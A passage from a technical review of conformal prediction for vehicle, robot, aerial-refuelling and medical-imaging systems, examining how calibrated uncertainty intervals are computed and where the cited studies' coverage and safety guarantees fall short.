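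Three networks of different designs each output a distance and a variance. The system averages the distances and combines the variances with the disagreement between the networks to get one distance μ and one standard deviation σ. With the scaled score described earlier, the interval is μ ± qσ. Li and colleagues trained the networks on 29,580 examples from the CARLA driving simulator and calibrated on another 10,000. All the examples showed the same model of car at noon in clear weather.

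The controller also needs the closing speed, which it calculates from two successive distance estimates and the car's own acceleration. If both distances are within their intervals, the closing speed is within its interval. Each distance can fall outside its interval with probability up to α, so all three values are within their intervals with probability at least 1 − 2α. With 80% intervals, as in the study's plots, the guarantee is only 60%.

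The speed interval can be wide. If each distance is uncertain by 0.5 m and the images are one second apart, the closing speed is uncertain by 1 m/s. With images a tenth of a second apart, it is uncertain by 10 m/s. Calculating the fastest possible approach requires both upper and lower distance bounds, because it combines the largest earlier distance with the smallest current one.

Every 0.1 seconds, the controller plans accelerations for the next three seconds. It predicts a range of possible gaps for each second, and the range widens as the speed uncertainty accumulates. In the first example, an uncertainty of 0.5 m grows to 3.5 m after three seconds. The plan must keep the whole range above 10 m, with braking of at most 6 m/s². The prediction assumes that the vehicle in front keeps its speed. If that vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for three seconds, it travels 27 m less than predicted, far more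 than the perception margin in this example.

With a fixed q, the controller might find no plan that satisfies the limit. It therefore chooses q along with the accelerations, and favours plans that allow a larger q. It then counts how many calibration scores are at most q. If 9,500 of the 10,000 are, the estimated miss rate is 5%, and the controller reports that the plan is safe with a probability of at least 90%. If no plan is safe even with q = 0, the car brakes as hard as it can.

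The ranking proof requires q to be fixed before the new image arrives, but here q depends on the image, so the proof does not support the reported probability. q will tend to be small when the other vehicle is close, and the networks' errors may then be larger, relative to σ, than in the calibration set as a whole. Kim and Huang found this pattern in MonoProb. If it holds here, the reported probability would be too high when the car is nearest to a collision.

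Li and colleagues report good coverage in clear weather at the 80% level, but they show it in a plot of one changing gap and give no measured percentage. The intervals widened beyond 20 m, where the vehicle in front was little more than a black pixel. At the top speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 33 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it needs good estimates at distances where its images contain little information.

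The intervals also widened at night, in heavy rain and when the researchers altered the pixels to mislead the networks. Wider intervals are a useful warning, but the calibration images included none of these conditions, and the researchers report no coverage percentages for them. Stronger attacks required wider intervals to reach a given coverage, so the original q was no longer reliable.

In the one driving run shown in the paper, the car started too close to the vehicle ahead, braked hard and returned to a safe gap after two seconds. When the vehicle ahead slowed down, the car matched its speed and kept its distance. Perception took about 14 ms per step and the control calculation less than 0.1 ms, so the method is fast enough for real-time use. The study reports no collision rate over many runs and no comparison with the same controller without conformal intervals. It therefore shows that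 the parts work together, but not that the intervals made driving safer.

### Calibrating by pixel or by scene

The cruise controller needs one distance, but a depth map has one for every pixel. Haroon and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate calibration example, although they note that pixels on one object are not independent. Their sensor projects stripes onto an object and calculates depth from how the surface distorts them. They tested the method on synthetic images of objects about 1.5 to 2.1 m away. For each pixel, σ was the disagreement between five versions of a network saved during training.

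The calibration set contained about two million pixels, but they came from only five objects, each seen from six viewpoints. The new network, PhiCalNet, covered 84% of test pixels with a 90% target and 91% with a 95% target. An older design, calibrated on the same objects, covered 95% and 97.7% at those targets.

With two million independent examples, chance in the calibration set would move coverage by only about 0.02 percentage points. Errors of five or six points are typical with about 20 independent examples. The test set had only five objects, which adds further variation. Haroon and colleagues give the small set and the correlation between pixels as the likely cause of PhiCalNet's shortfall, and suggest calibrating with one score per object.

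The older network's higher coverage came from wide intervals. At the 95% target they averaged 297 mm, although the depth of the objects spanned only about 80 mm. PhiCalNet's intervals averaged 25 mm. Its largest errors occurred at the pixels where the saved versions disagreed most, so scaling by σ widened the intervals for those pixels. Removing the 5% of pixels with the most disagreement cut PhiCalNet's root-mean-square error by 64%, compared with 3.5% for the older network.

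Using many more scenes corrects the average but not the differences between scenes. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, used 13 data sets, including KITTI, to test seven models that reconstruct a 3D scene from several images. The models output a confidence for each pixel, which the researchers converted into an expected error. In the median case, the actual error differed from this value by a factor of 2.4.

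Deng and colleagues fitted several corrections on half of the scenes in each data set and tested them on the other half. The table gives medians over 168 combinations of model, data set and output type, with a 90% coverage target. The last column shows the share of test scenes whose own coverage was between 85% and 95%.

| Correction to the expected error | Coverage over all pixels | Scenes within five points of the target |
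|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0% |
| One factor for each data set | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| One factor for each of 14 confidence levels | 90.2% | 33.3% |
| Power law with two constants | 90.5% | 33.3% |
| One factor for each test scene, fitted to its true depths | 91.4% | 86.7% |

The power law raises the expected error to a fitted power and multiplies it by a constant. This corrects models that are more overconfident where their confidence is highest. Using a separate factor for each confidence level works equally well on average, but jumps between the levels can change which pixels appear most uncertain.

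Neither correction brought more than a third of scenes close to the target, because the same confidence value corresponded to larger errors in some scenes than in others. Four published methods that gave more weight to similar calibration frames did not raise this share. Only the correction that used a scene's own true depths came close, and a car on a new street doesn't have those depths.

Calibrating by scene changes the guarantee. One option is to record, for each calibration scene, the error that 90% of its pixels stay below. Applying the ranking rule to these values gives a margin that, with a probability of at least 90%, covers at least 90% of the pixels in a new scene. A stricter option, similar to the one Dixit and colleagues used for their robot, is to record the worst error in each scene, but a few pixels with large errors can then make the margin too wide to use.

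Both options still need at least nine calibration scenes for a finite 90% margin. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that five scenes are too few. Taking the largest of the five scenes' scores guarantees only 83% coverage (5/6), however many pixels each scene contains. Haroon and colleagues recommend per-object calibration but have only five calibration objects, so they have too few for it, at least at the 90% and 95% levels they tested.

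Choosing a margin by hand does not guarantee a reliable interval. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put a fixed 20% band around the inverse depths from two pretrained networks in ten indoor scenes, and combined it with an assumed limit on how steeply depth can change. In some cases the resulting range was narrow enough to imply a depth error of at most 5%. Where they could check this against measurements, the error exceeded 5% in all 169 cases for Depth Anything V2 and in 409 of 503 for ZoeDepth.

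## Trials in which vehicles and robots act on the bounds

In a closed-loop trial, a vehicle or robot acts on the bounds and its actions determine what its sensors record next, so researchers can count collisions and completed tasks directly. Engineers cannot infer these outcomes from coverage on stored images. An interval that misses the true distance does no harm if the pedestrian is far from the car's path, and a margin that always contains the obstacle may be so wide that a robot finds no way past.

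*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a trial in which a simulated robot with a depth sensor had to reach a goal among obstacles. In the cases shown, the robot collided when its map added no margin to the obstacles' estimated size. With a standard safety controller, it ran out of permitted actions and never reached the goal. The full method, with a conformal margin calibrated on 5,000 samples for 95% coverage, succeeded in 96.1% of runs. It also used a different controller, so its success can't be attributed to the margin alone.

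### How a margin changes what the robot sees

When a robot acts on a calibrated margin, its path changes, which can change the detector errors the margin has to cover. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose engineers calibrate a margin on images a robot recorded while crossing a room full of chairs. The margin makes the chairs take up more of the robot's map, so the robot chooses a wider path and sees them from other angles. If the detector makes larger errors from those angles, the margin is too small. Recalibrating on the new path gives a new margin, which changes the path again. Rahaman and colleagues use generated calibration data to handle a change in traffic density, which is a shift that the margin does not cause.

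People and other vehicles can also react to the robot. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) put margins around the predicted positions of pedestrians at a simulated junction and planned a car's path outside those margins. Their safety proof assumes that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. The researchers consider this approximately true for a cautious car, but a pedestrian may well step into the road because the car has slowed down.

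Two later papers drop this assumption. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) searches for a margin that still has the required coverage after other road users have reacted to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) changes the robot's behaviour in steps and widens the margin at each step by the most that the change could add to the errors. For example, a 1 m margin becomes 1.2 m if the change can add at most 0.2 m. This requires a known limit on how strongly others react.

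### Coverage at each moment and safety over a whole trip

A 99% guarantee at each step can provide no guarantee for a whole trip. Over 100 steps, miss rates of 1% can add up to 100%, so the guaranteed probability of a trip without a miss is zero. The actual share of trips without a miss would be about 37% if the misses were independent, and 99% if they always fell in the same trips.

Lindemann and colleagues use a union bound, which divides the tolerated miss rate by the number of steps, as the Bonferroni correction does for the edges of a box. For 90% safety over 100 steps, each step needs 99.9% coverage, which requires at least 999 recorded trips. The margins become wide, especially for predictions far ahead, so the planner may find no permitted path. Replanning at every step with fresh predictions reduces this problem.

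Using each trip's worst error as its single calibration score avoids the division. The guarantee then covers all steps of a new trip together, and nine calibration trips are enough for a finite 90% margin.

However, the worst error tends to come from the prediction furthest ahead, which would give a prediction for the next half-second the same wide margin as one for five seconds ahead. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore weight the errors before taking the maximum:

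R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T).

Here R_t is the error at step t. If q is the calibrated limit for R, the margin at step t is q/w_t, so a step with ten times the weight gets a margin a tenth as wide. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights using a separate set of trips, which keeps the score fixed during calibration. For pedestrian paths and the altitude of a fighter jet, their margins were much smaller than those from the union bound.

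### A walking robot among chairs

The margin changes the trip, so calibrating on whole trips doesn't solve the feedback problem. Dixit and colleagues therefore made their calibration independent of the path. Their perception model, 3DETR, is a pretrained network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in a cloud of depth measurements. Each environment has one score, the box enlargement required at its worst sampled position. Obstacles hidden from a position don't count toward the enlargement required there.

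The 400 calibration environments were simulated rooms of 8 by 8 m with one to five chairs. In each room, Dixit and colleagues checked the same 2,000 positions from which the planner builds its paths. The planner can choose any route through these positions without invalidating the guarantee. Between these positions, the method relies on nearby views having similar errors.

For a safety target of 85%, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 m on every side, which turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle 2 m wide. The robot recovers some of this space by treating a spot as occupied only if every enlarged prediction so far includes it. This works because the guarantee covers all positions at once, and if every prediction contains the whole chair, so does their overlap. If the guarantee held only for each view separately, one prediction that missed part of a chair could remove that part from the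 map for the rest of the trip.

The main comparison was with a conformal margin of only 0.05 m, which limits the miss rate averaged over positions and rooms. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot using this margin collided in 14 and mapped part of a chair as free space in 54. With the full method, the robot did neither in any room.

Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures of the averaged margin to closed-loop shift, but the trials also used a stricter error criterion than the calibration. The averaged margin allows errors in 15% of individual views, whereas a trial failed if any view led to a mapping error. Many trials would therefore fail even if the robot's path had no effect on the errors.

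In a second test, the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal, which moved the robot's positions further from the calibration distribution. With the averaged margin, mapping errors rose from 54% to 64% of trials, but collisions fell from 14% to 2%. The paper's text nevertheless says that the shift leads to higher collision rates. With the full method, mapping errors rose from 0% to 2%, and there were still no collisions.

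Wider margins reduced task success. Dixit and colleagues used part of the calibration data to fine-tune the detector. With 200 rooms for fine-tuning and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m, because a smaller calibration set needs a stricter threshold for the same confidence, and the success rate fell to 76%. The robot had no collisions with either split.

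The researchers then tested a four-legged robot in 30 layouts of real chairs, using a margin calibrated in simulation. It was safe in 27 layouts, or 90%. With the averaged margin, it made a mapping error in every layout and hit a chair in half of them. The difference is large, but 30 trials are too few to confirm the 85% target, since a robot with a true safety rate of 80% would be safe in 27 or more about one time in eight. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, more than most calibration rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. The method assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover people walking through the room.

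### Refuelling an aircraft in flight

In probe-and-drogue refuelling, a tanker trails a basket on a hose and the receiving aircraft flies a probe into it. Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated the final approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*. A camera detects the basket, and a filter combines the basket's position with data from satellite positioning and flight instruments to estimate the three-dimensional displacement from probe to basket.

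If e is the difference between the true and the estimated displacement, the nonconformity score is

s = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the calibration errors. The matrix adjusts for the spread in each direction and for the way errors in different directions vary together. Displacements with a score of at most q form an ellipsoid, and Jang and colleagues use the box around it. At a 90% target, this gave an allowance of 0.082 m along the approach, 0.118 m sideways and 0.093 m vertically.

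The controller updates its plan about four times a second. Without margins, the planned crossing must be within 0.389 m of the basket's centre, both sideways and vertically. Subtracting the conformal allowance leaves 0.271 m sideways. A further margin of 0.267 m covers the motion of the basket and the aircraft. The researchers calculated this margin from a model of the flight dynamics, without conformal prediction. With both margins, the planned crossing must be within 3 mm of the centre sideways and 29 mm vertically.

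The table compares four versions of the controller, each tested in 50 simulated approaches with the same set of random disturbances. A crossing counts as centred if the probe passes within 0.30 m of the basket's centre. The last column gives the root-mean-square roll command, a measure of how much the aircraft had to manoeuvre.

| Margins | Centred crossings | Median error | 90th percentile of error | Roll command |
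|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 50 | 0.231 m | 0.403 m | 0.22° |
| Conformal allowance only | 38 of 50 | 0.230 m | 0.373 m | 0.25° |
| Motion margins only | 43 of 50 | 0.176 m | 0.304 m | 0.33° |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 0.175 m | 0.286 m | 0.48° |

Most of the improvement came from the motion margins. The conformal allowance added four centred crossings when used alone and two when combined with the motion margins, and both differences could be due to chance. The study does not show that calibration itself improved docking, because any smaller target makes the controller aim closer to the centre and the study did not test an uncalibrated allowance of similar size.

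The calibration data came from seven approaches flown by a different controller. Jang and colleagues kept only measurements from the last metre before contact and drew a random tenth from each approach, 481 in total. They acknowledge that these data do not meet the exchangeability condition. They believe that data from real approaches are closer to those met in use than data from a grid of artificial positions would be, and that random sampling weakens the correlation between successive measurements.

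However, random sampling cannot remove an error that persists throughout an approach. If each approach counts as one example, there are only seven, and even using the largest of their scores as the bound guarantees only 87.5% coverage. The researchers also computed Σ from the same 481 errors, which violates an assumption of the ranking proof, although this probably matters little with so many measurements.

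On one further flight, the ellipsoid contained the true displacement in 716 of 790 measurements, or 90.6%. This is close to the target, but it comes from a single flight and does not show whether the 74 misses occurred together just before contact.

### Alarms that miss a chosen share of dangers

A bound can trigger a warning instead of steering a vehicle. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tune an alarm so that it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe situations. A model predicts how close other vehicles will come, and a situation is unsafe if, without a warning, the true gap would fall below a set limit. Calibration uses only unsafe examples, much as class-wise calibration uses the examples of one class.

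Suppose engineers have 39 unsafe examples and want to miss at most 5% of dangers. They record the predicted gap in each example. In a new situation, the system stays silent only if the predicted gap is larger than in at least 38 of the 39. If the new situation is in fact unsafe, its predicted gap is equally likely to take any of 40 positions in the ranking. Only the top two produce no warning, so the miss rate is 2/40, or 5%. For M unsafe examples and a setting ε, rounding in the paper's procedure can add up to one rank, so its general bound is

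P(no warning | unsafe) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1).

As with any class-wise calibration, the guarantee does not depend on how common unsafe situations are, so engineers can collect them deliberately.

Luo and colleagues emphasise that their method needs little data. In their comparison, the number of examples required grows as 1/ε for their method and as 1/ε² for a two-parameter guarantee. For a 5% miss rate and 99% confidence, their formula for the two-parameter guarantee gives 922 unsafe examples. The exact calculation described earlier gives only 90, provided the alarm sounds for every predicted gap up to the largest among those examples. Their method therefore saves less data than the comparison suggests.

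With 39 examples, about 9% of calibration sets would give an alarm that misses more than 10% of dangers, and every car in a fleet using that alarm would have the same high miss rate. Luo and colleagues point out that such correlated failures matter little to a driver who rarely faces a collision but more to a company with many vehicles.

They tested the alarm on two collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Lyft, taking one trajectory from each scene to avoid correlated examples. With about 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the bound. On nuScenes, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. If the system checked for danger once a second, even a rate of 0.5% would mean 18 false alarms an hour.

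With a target miss rate of 6% on Lyft, the variance in miss rates between splits was 0.0014. This is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the target, although the paper describes the variation between splits as very low. Because each scene supplied only one trajectory, the test cannot show whether an alarm that fails once in a drive is likely to fail again in the same drive.

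A second experiment used simulated robot grasps. A network predicted each grasp's chance of success, and the alarm had to identify the grasps that would fail. With the bound on the miss rate set at 5%, the alarm missed 5% of failures and sounded for 11% of successful grasps. With the bound at 10%, it missed 10% of failures and sounded for 4% of successful grasps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the alarm sounded for 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

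In all these tests, the outcomes had already been recorded or simulated, so no alarm could change them. A driver who brakes after a warning may prevent the unsafe situation, and one who gets used to warnings may drive less carefully. Luo and colleagues leave this effect to future work. Drivers' responses to the alarm also make recalibration harder, because new recordings no longer show what would have happened without it.

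## Medical images and physiological signals

A single scan of one patient can produce hundreds of image slices, and a day's electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) can contain about 100,000 heartbeats. Like frames from one drive, these measurements share many of their errors, so the size of the calibration set should be counted in patients. Public data do not always allow this. The breast ultrasound collection BUSI contains 780 images from 600 women but does not record which images belong to the same woman. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) therefore had to assume that the BUSI images were independent.

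The two kinds of error also differ in the harm they can cause. A missed tumour may go untreated, while a false alarm may lead to another scan or a biopsy. Engineers can limit the missed share and accept more false alarms, but a clinician has to be able to use the result. An outline that contains the whole tumour and half of the liver meets a limit on missed tissue but doesn't help a clinician plan an operation.

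### Lowering the threshold until enough of the lesion is inside

A segmentation network outlines a lesion by giving each pixel a probability of belonging to it and marking the pixels at or above a threshold. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels. The network gives 80 of them a probability of at least 0.5, another 12 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the last 8 a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 misses 20% of the lesion, 0.2 misses 8%, and 0.05 misses nothing. Each time the threshold is lowered, the outline also takes in more healthy pixels.

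Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold that keeps the average missed share within the limit. With 19 calibration patients and a limit of 10%, their missed shares can add up to at most 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. In the invented example below, 18 patients have lesions like the one just described. For the nineteenth patient, the network gives every lesion pixel a probability below 0.05.

| Threshold | Missed in each of 18 lesions | Missed in the nineteenth | Sum of missed shares | Outline of a 100-pixel lesion |
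|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 4.6 | 85 pixels |
| 0.2 | 8% | 100% | 2.44 | 127 pixels |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 210 pixels |

At the 0.05 threshold that the procedure accepts, eighteen patients have outlines twice the size of their lesions, and the nineteenth patient's lesion is still missed entirely. For new patients, the guarantee would allow one lesion in ten to be missed entirely, provided the outlines contained all the others.

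Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this procedure on images of polyps, growths on the wall of the gut. They pooled 1,781 images from five public collections and used 1,000 for calibration. With a limit of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, which is as close to the limit as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. However, two of the collections consist of frames from colonoscopy videos, so images of the same polyp could appear in both the calibration and the test data.

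### Lesions that are badly outlined or missed entirely

*Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) provides a different guarantee, that the missed share of a lesion stays below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − α. For each calibration lesion, the method finds a critical threshold, the highest at which the missed share stays within the tolerance. It then applies the ranking rule to these thresholds.

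With 19 lesions and both ε and α set to 10%, the ranking rule selects the second-lowest critical threshold. In the example above, that threshold is at least 0.2, so the outline is at most 127 pixels instead of 210. The threshold can be higher because the nineteenth lesion counts as one failure no matter how much of it is missed. One lesion in ten may still be outlined badly or not at all.

Marking healthy tissue as diseased is sometimes the more serious error, for instance when a surgeon wants to remove only tissue that is very probably diseased. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks the predicted mask by raising the threshold or removing layers of pixels from its edge. Calibration keeps the proportion of false positives in an image below a chosen tolerance with high probability. The shrunken masks met this target on a collection of polyp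 images. An enlarged and a shrunken mask could be shown together, like the outer and inner boxes used for objects, but guaranteeing both at once would require dividing the permitted error between them.

A limit on the fraction of diseased pixels missed gives little protection to small lesions. Suppose a patient has a tumour of 9,900 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and a separate metastasis of 100. An outline that contains the tumour but not the metastasis misses only 1% of the diseased tissue but half of the lesions. Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga (2026) point out in *Beyond morphological dilation* that a network can achieve a high overlap score without finding every separate part of a tumour.

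Conformal risk control can use the share of missed lesions as its loss, but lowering the threshold may not reduce that loss enough. Paul and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zheng and Ray of tumours in combined PET and CT scans, in which a single threshold could certify a limit on missed tumour voxels but not on missed lesions. The network had given some lesions no support, so no threshold could recover them. Marking the whole scan would formally meet the limit, as in the nineteenth patient's case, but would give a radiologist no useful information.

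Detection has a similar difficulty, as the many false alarms in the lung-nodule study by Hulsman and colleagues showed. For other tasks, limiting false detections is more useful. *Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (2025) counts follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in images of ovaries. The count helps researchers assess how a disease or treatment affects fertility, and false detections would inflate it. The method guarantees a chosen level of precision.

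Precision alone does not bound the number of follicles in an ovary. If 90% of 50 detections are correct, 45 are real follicles, but the ovary could contain 90. To get an interval for the total, a researcher must also limit the number of missed follicles or calibrate directly on the error in the count.

### How much outlines grow on heart and pancreas scans

The amount of healthy tissue inside an enlarged outline depends on the network's probabilities. Neural networks tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold can suddenly add large areas. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, smooth the probabilities before calibration:

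1. Run the segmentation network to get a probability for every pixel.
2. Use DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, to describe each pixel by a list of numbers, and find the 20 pixels with the most similar descriptions.
3. Replace each pixel's probability with a weighted average of those 20 pixels' probabilities, with more weight on closer matches.
4. Repeat the averaging ten times, then choose the threshold by conformal risk control.

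The averaging is called a random walk because its weights can be treated as the chances of stepping from one pixel to another. It can remove an isolated false patch or fill a gap. Gaillochet and colleagues compared it with ordinary risk control on the raw probabilities and with Consema, a method that adds layers of pixels around the original outline.

The table gives the growth in area at a 10% limit on the missed share. A value of 2 means that the calibrated outline has twice the area of the original. (This is the area ratio itself, not its square root as in the detection studies.)

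| Structure and scan | Share inside the original outline | Growth with raw probabilities | Growth with added layers | Growth with random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, MRI | 86% | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| Right ventricle, MRI | 85% | 2.39 | 2.64 | 1.35 |
| Heart, ultrasound | 87% | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.23 |
| Pancreas, CT | 58% | 50.64 | 17.38 | 4.34 |

After calibration, the outlines contained 92% to 98% of the structure on average, so every method met the limit. For the pancreas, ordinary risk control did so by marking 50 times the original area. The random walk reduced this to about four times, which is still far too much for measuring the organ.

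Much of the growth probably comes from having only 20 calibration images. After allowing for the unseen case, the average missed share on those images can be at most 5.5% with a 10% limit and 0.25% with a 5% limit. At the 5% limit, the pancreas outlines grew 140-fold with raw probabilities and 16-fold with the random walk. A test on heart ultrasound supports this explanation. When Gaillochet and colleagues increased the calibration set from 20 to 100 images, the average share inside the outline fell from 95.4% to 92.4%, closer to the 90% target. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the true outline from 0 to 100, rose from 79.8 to 82.7. The random walk's advantage might therefore be smaller with more calibration data, but the study compared the methods only with 20 images.

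At a 20% limit, the original heart outlines already missed less than allowed. The random walk then made them 6% to 12% smaller and raised their Dice scores by 1 to 4 points, which suggests it removed false patches. On the pancreas, it covered only 78% against a target of 80%, although the paper says it kept the required coverage. The random walk's settings were chosen to maximise the Dice score on the calibration images, which breaks the assumption that the conformal score is fixed before calibration. With only three runs, chance could also explain the shortfall.

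For the MRI and CT tests, the researchers used only the slice from each scan in which the structure was largest. This avoids treating many slices from one patient as separate examples. It also leaves out the slices near the ends of an organ, where the structure is small and may be harder to outline.

### Warnings about errors far from the outline

A clinician can also keep the original outline and review only the places where it is probably wrong. Paul and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the probability of an error at every pixel. This second network learned from the segmentation network's mistakes on images it had not been trained on, because mistakes on its training images would have been unrealistically rare. A warning marks the pixels where the estimated probability exceeds a calibrated threshold.

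The loss is the share of mislabelled pixels that carry no warning, averaged over images that contain mislabelled pixels. Most errors lie in thin strips along the lesion's outline, so a system can meet an overall limit on the loss by placing warnings there. A reviewer who follows the outline would probably notice those errors anyway, but could overlook a missed part of the lesion farther away. Paul and colleagues therefore set one threshold for pixels within 5 pixels of the predicted outline and another for the rest of the image, and limit the loss to 20% in each region.

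The method was tested on 325 skin images and 98 breast ultrasound images. The last column below gives the share of missed lesion regions of at least 25 pixels that the warnings flagged.

| Images | Thresholds | Errors without a warning, near the outline | Errors without a warning, elsewhere | Area with warnings | Missed regions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | One for the whole image | 13.7% | 31.8% | 9.8% | 72.2% |
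| Skin | One for each region | 18.8% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 81.8% |
| Breast | One for the whole image | 11.8% | 36.4% | 15.1% | 61.1% |
| Breast | One for each region | 17.6% | 20.9% | 20.0% | 76.3% |

With a single threshold, the warnings met the overall limit but left about a third of distant errors uncovered. Separate thresholds brought the share of distant errors left uncovered close to 20% on both kinds of image. The rate for breast images was 20.9%, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Over 500 random redivisions of the calibration and test images, the rate averaged 19.3% but exceeded 20% in 43% of them. Only 49 breast images in the calibration set contained distant errors.

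The extra warnings are spread unevenly across images. With separate thresholds, warnings covered more than 38.5% of the image in one breast scan in 20. Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% raised the average warned area to 18.9% for skin images and 30.9% for breast images. Paul and colleagues also tried a guarantee for individual images, allowing at most 5% of cases to have more than 20% of a region's errors without a warning. This raised the average warned area to 23.7% for skin images and 38.6% for breast images, and they consider the breast figure probably unacceptable for review.

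The figures for flagged regions use a lenient definition, which counts a missed region as flagged if warnings cover at least a tenth of it. When Paul and colleagues required warnings to cover half of the region, they flagged 53.7% of missed regions in skin images and 46.9% in breast images. In one test case, the segmentation network missed a small lesion entirely and the second network responded only weakly to it, so the warnings covered only part of the lesion. A lower threshold could have covered the rest, but it would also have flagged much of the image.

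Malignant breast lesions had the highest share of distant errors without a warning, at 22.4%, compared with 19.3% for benign ones. Only 21 malignant test images contained distant errors, so the difference may be due to chance. The guarantee does not cover malignant lesions as a separate group. Calibrating them separately would be difficult because the diagnosis is unknown when the system draws its warnings.

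### Quantities computed from a reconstructed scan

Software reconstructs CT and MRI images from scanner measurements, and the reconstruction can be wrong even where it looks sharp. Conformal prediction can put an interval around each pixel value, but a single setting for the whole image may make the intervals too wide in organs that are easy to reconstruct and too narrow in others. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (2025) therefore calibrates a separate setting for each organ, so that the average share of pixels whose true values fall outside their intervals stays within the same limit in every organ.

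Clinicians often need a quantity computed from the image, such as the amount of body fat or the probability of a torn meniscus. Intervals for single pixels do not easily give an interval for such a quantity, because errors in neighbouring pixels can add up or cancel out. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) calibrate on the quantity itself in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*.

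One study uses accelerated knee MRI, in which the scanner collects only a fraction of the usual measurements to save time. With an eighth of the measurements, many different images fit the data. A generative model produces 32 of these images, and a classifier estimates the probability of a meniscus tear in each. The spread of the 32 probabilities gives an initial interval, which is then adjusted using the correction from conformalized quantile regression.

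Calibration treats the classifier's output on the full-scan image as the "true" value. If the classifier gives 0.70 on the full scan, an interval from 0.55 to 0.80 counts as correct even if the meniscus is intact. The interval therefore measures the uncertainty added by the faster scan, but not the classifier's own errors. Covering those errors too would require calibrating against diagnoses confirmed by other means, such as surgery.

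The classifier screened for five conditions, and the goal was for all five intervals to be correct in 90% of cases. If the errors were independent, each interval would need 97.9% coverage, because 0.979⁵ is about 0.90. In the test, using this 97.9% target gave joint coverage of 93.4%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Wen and colleagues instead converted the errors for each condition into percentiles, which makes them comparable, and used the largest percentile as the score. This gave joint coverage of 90.04%. The method resembles the max-rank correction for the four edges of a box, but takes the percentiles from a separate set of images, which preserves the guarantee even for small calibration sets.

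Intervals can also determine when a scan stops. In another experiment, the scanner started with a sixteenth of the measurements and collected more in stages until an upper bound on the image error fell below a set limit. Calibrating each stage separately gave less coverage than intended at the stage where the scan stopped, because the scan stops when the bound is low, and some bounds are low because they underestimate the error. Wen and colleagues restored the coverage by calibrating all five stages jointly, which made the scans longer.

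A version for the five conditions stopped when every interval was shorter than 0.1. The researchers chose this limit only for demonstration and say that setting a useful one would require expert guidance through clinical trials. They simulated the faster scans by deleting measurements from complete ones, so the experiments do not show how stopping a real scan early would affect a patient's movement or the scanner's operation.

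The 2,188 images for tuning, calibration and testing came from a public collection with many images of each knee. Wen and colleagues split them at random by image rather than by patient, so slices of the same knee could appear in both the calibration and the test data. Coverage for new patients could therefore be lower than the measured 90.04%.

### Heartbeats, blood pressure and glucose

With physiological signals, it is even easier to mistake many measurements for many patients. Paul and colleagues report that conformal methods have been applied to electrocardiograms. If a study split these recordings by heartbeat, it could calibrate and test a classifier on the same hearts, with the same electrode positions and unusual wave shapes. The imaging studies above provide no evidence about these signals, but an invented example can show what a convincing test would need to report.

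Suppose a wristband estimates blood pressure without a cuff, and its errors across all readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. ISO 81060-2, the international standard for automatic cuff monitors, allows this spread if the average error is no more than 5 mmHg. A 90% interval would be about ±13 mmHg, so a reading of 135 mmHg would give an interval from 122 to 148 mmHg. Because this interval includes 140 mmHg, a common threshold for high blood pressure, an error spread that the standard allows can leave it unclear whether a patient's blood pressure is high.

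Coverage can also differ greatly between patients. Suppose the wristband's average error varies between patients with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, and readings within one patient vary by a further 5.3 mmHg, so the total spread is again 8 mmHg. For a patient whose readings average 12 mmHg too high, the interval contains the true pressure only about 59% of the time. About one patient in 20 would have an average error at least this large in either direction. Coverage measured after shuffling all readings together would still be 90%, so it would not reveal these differences between patients.

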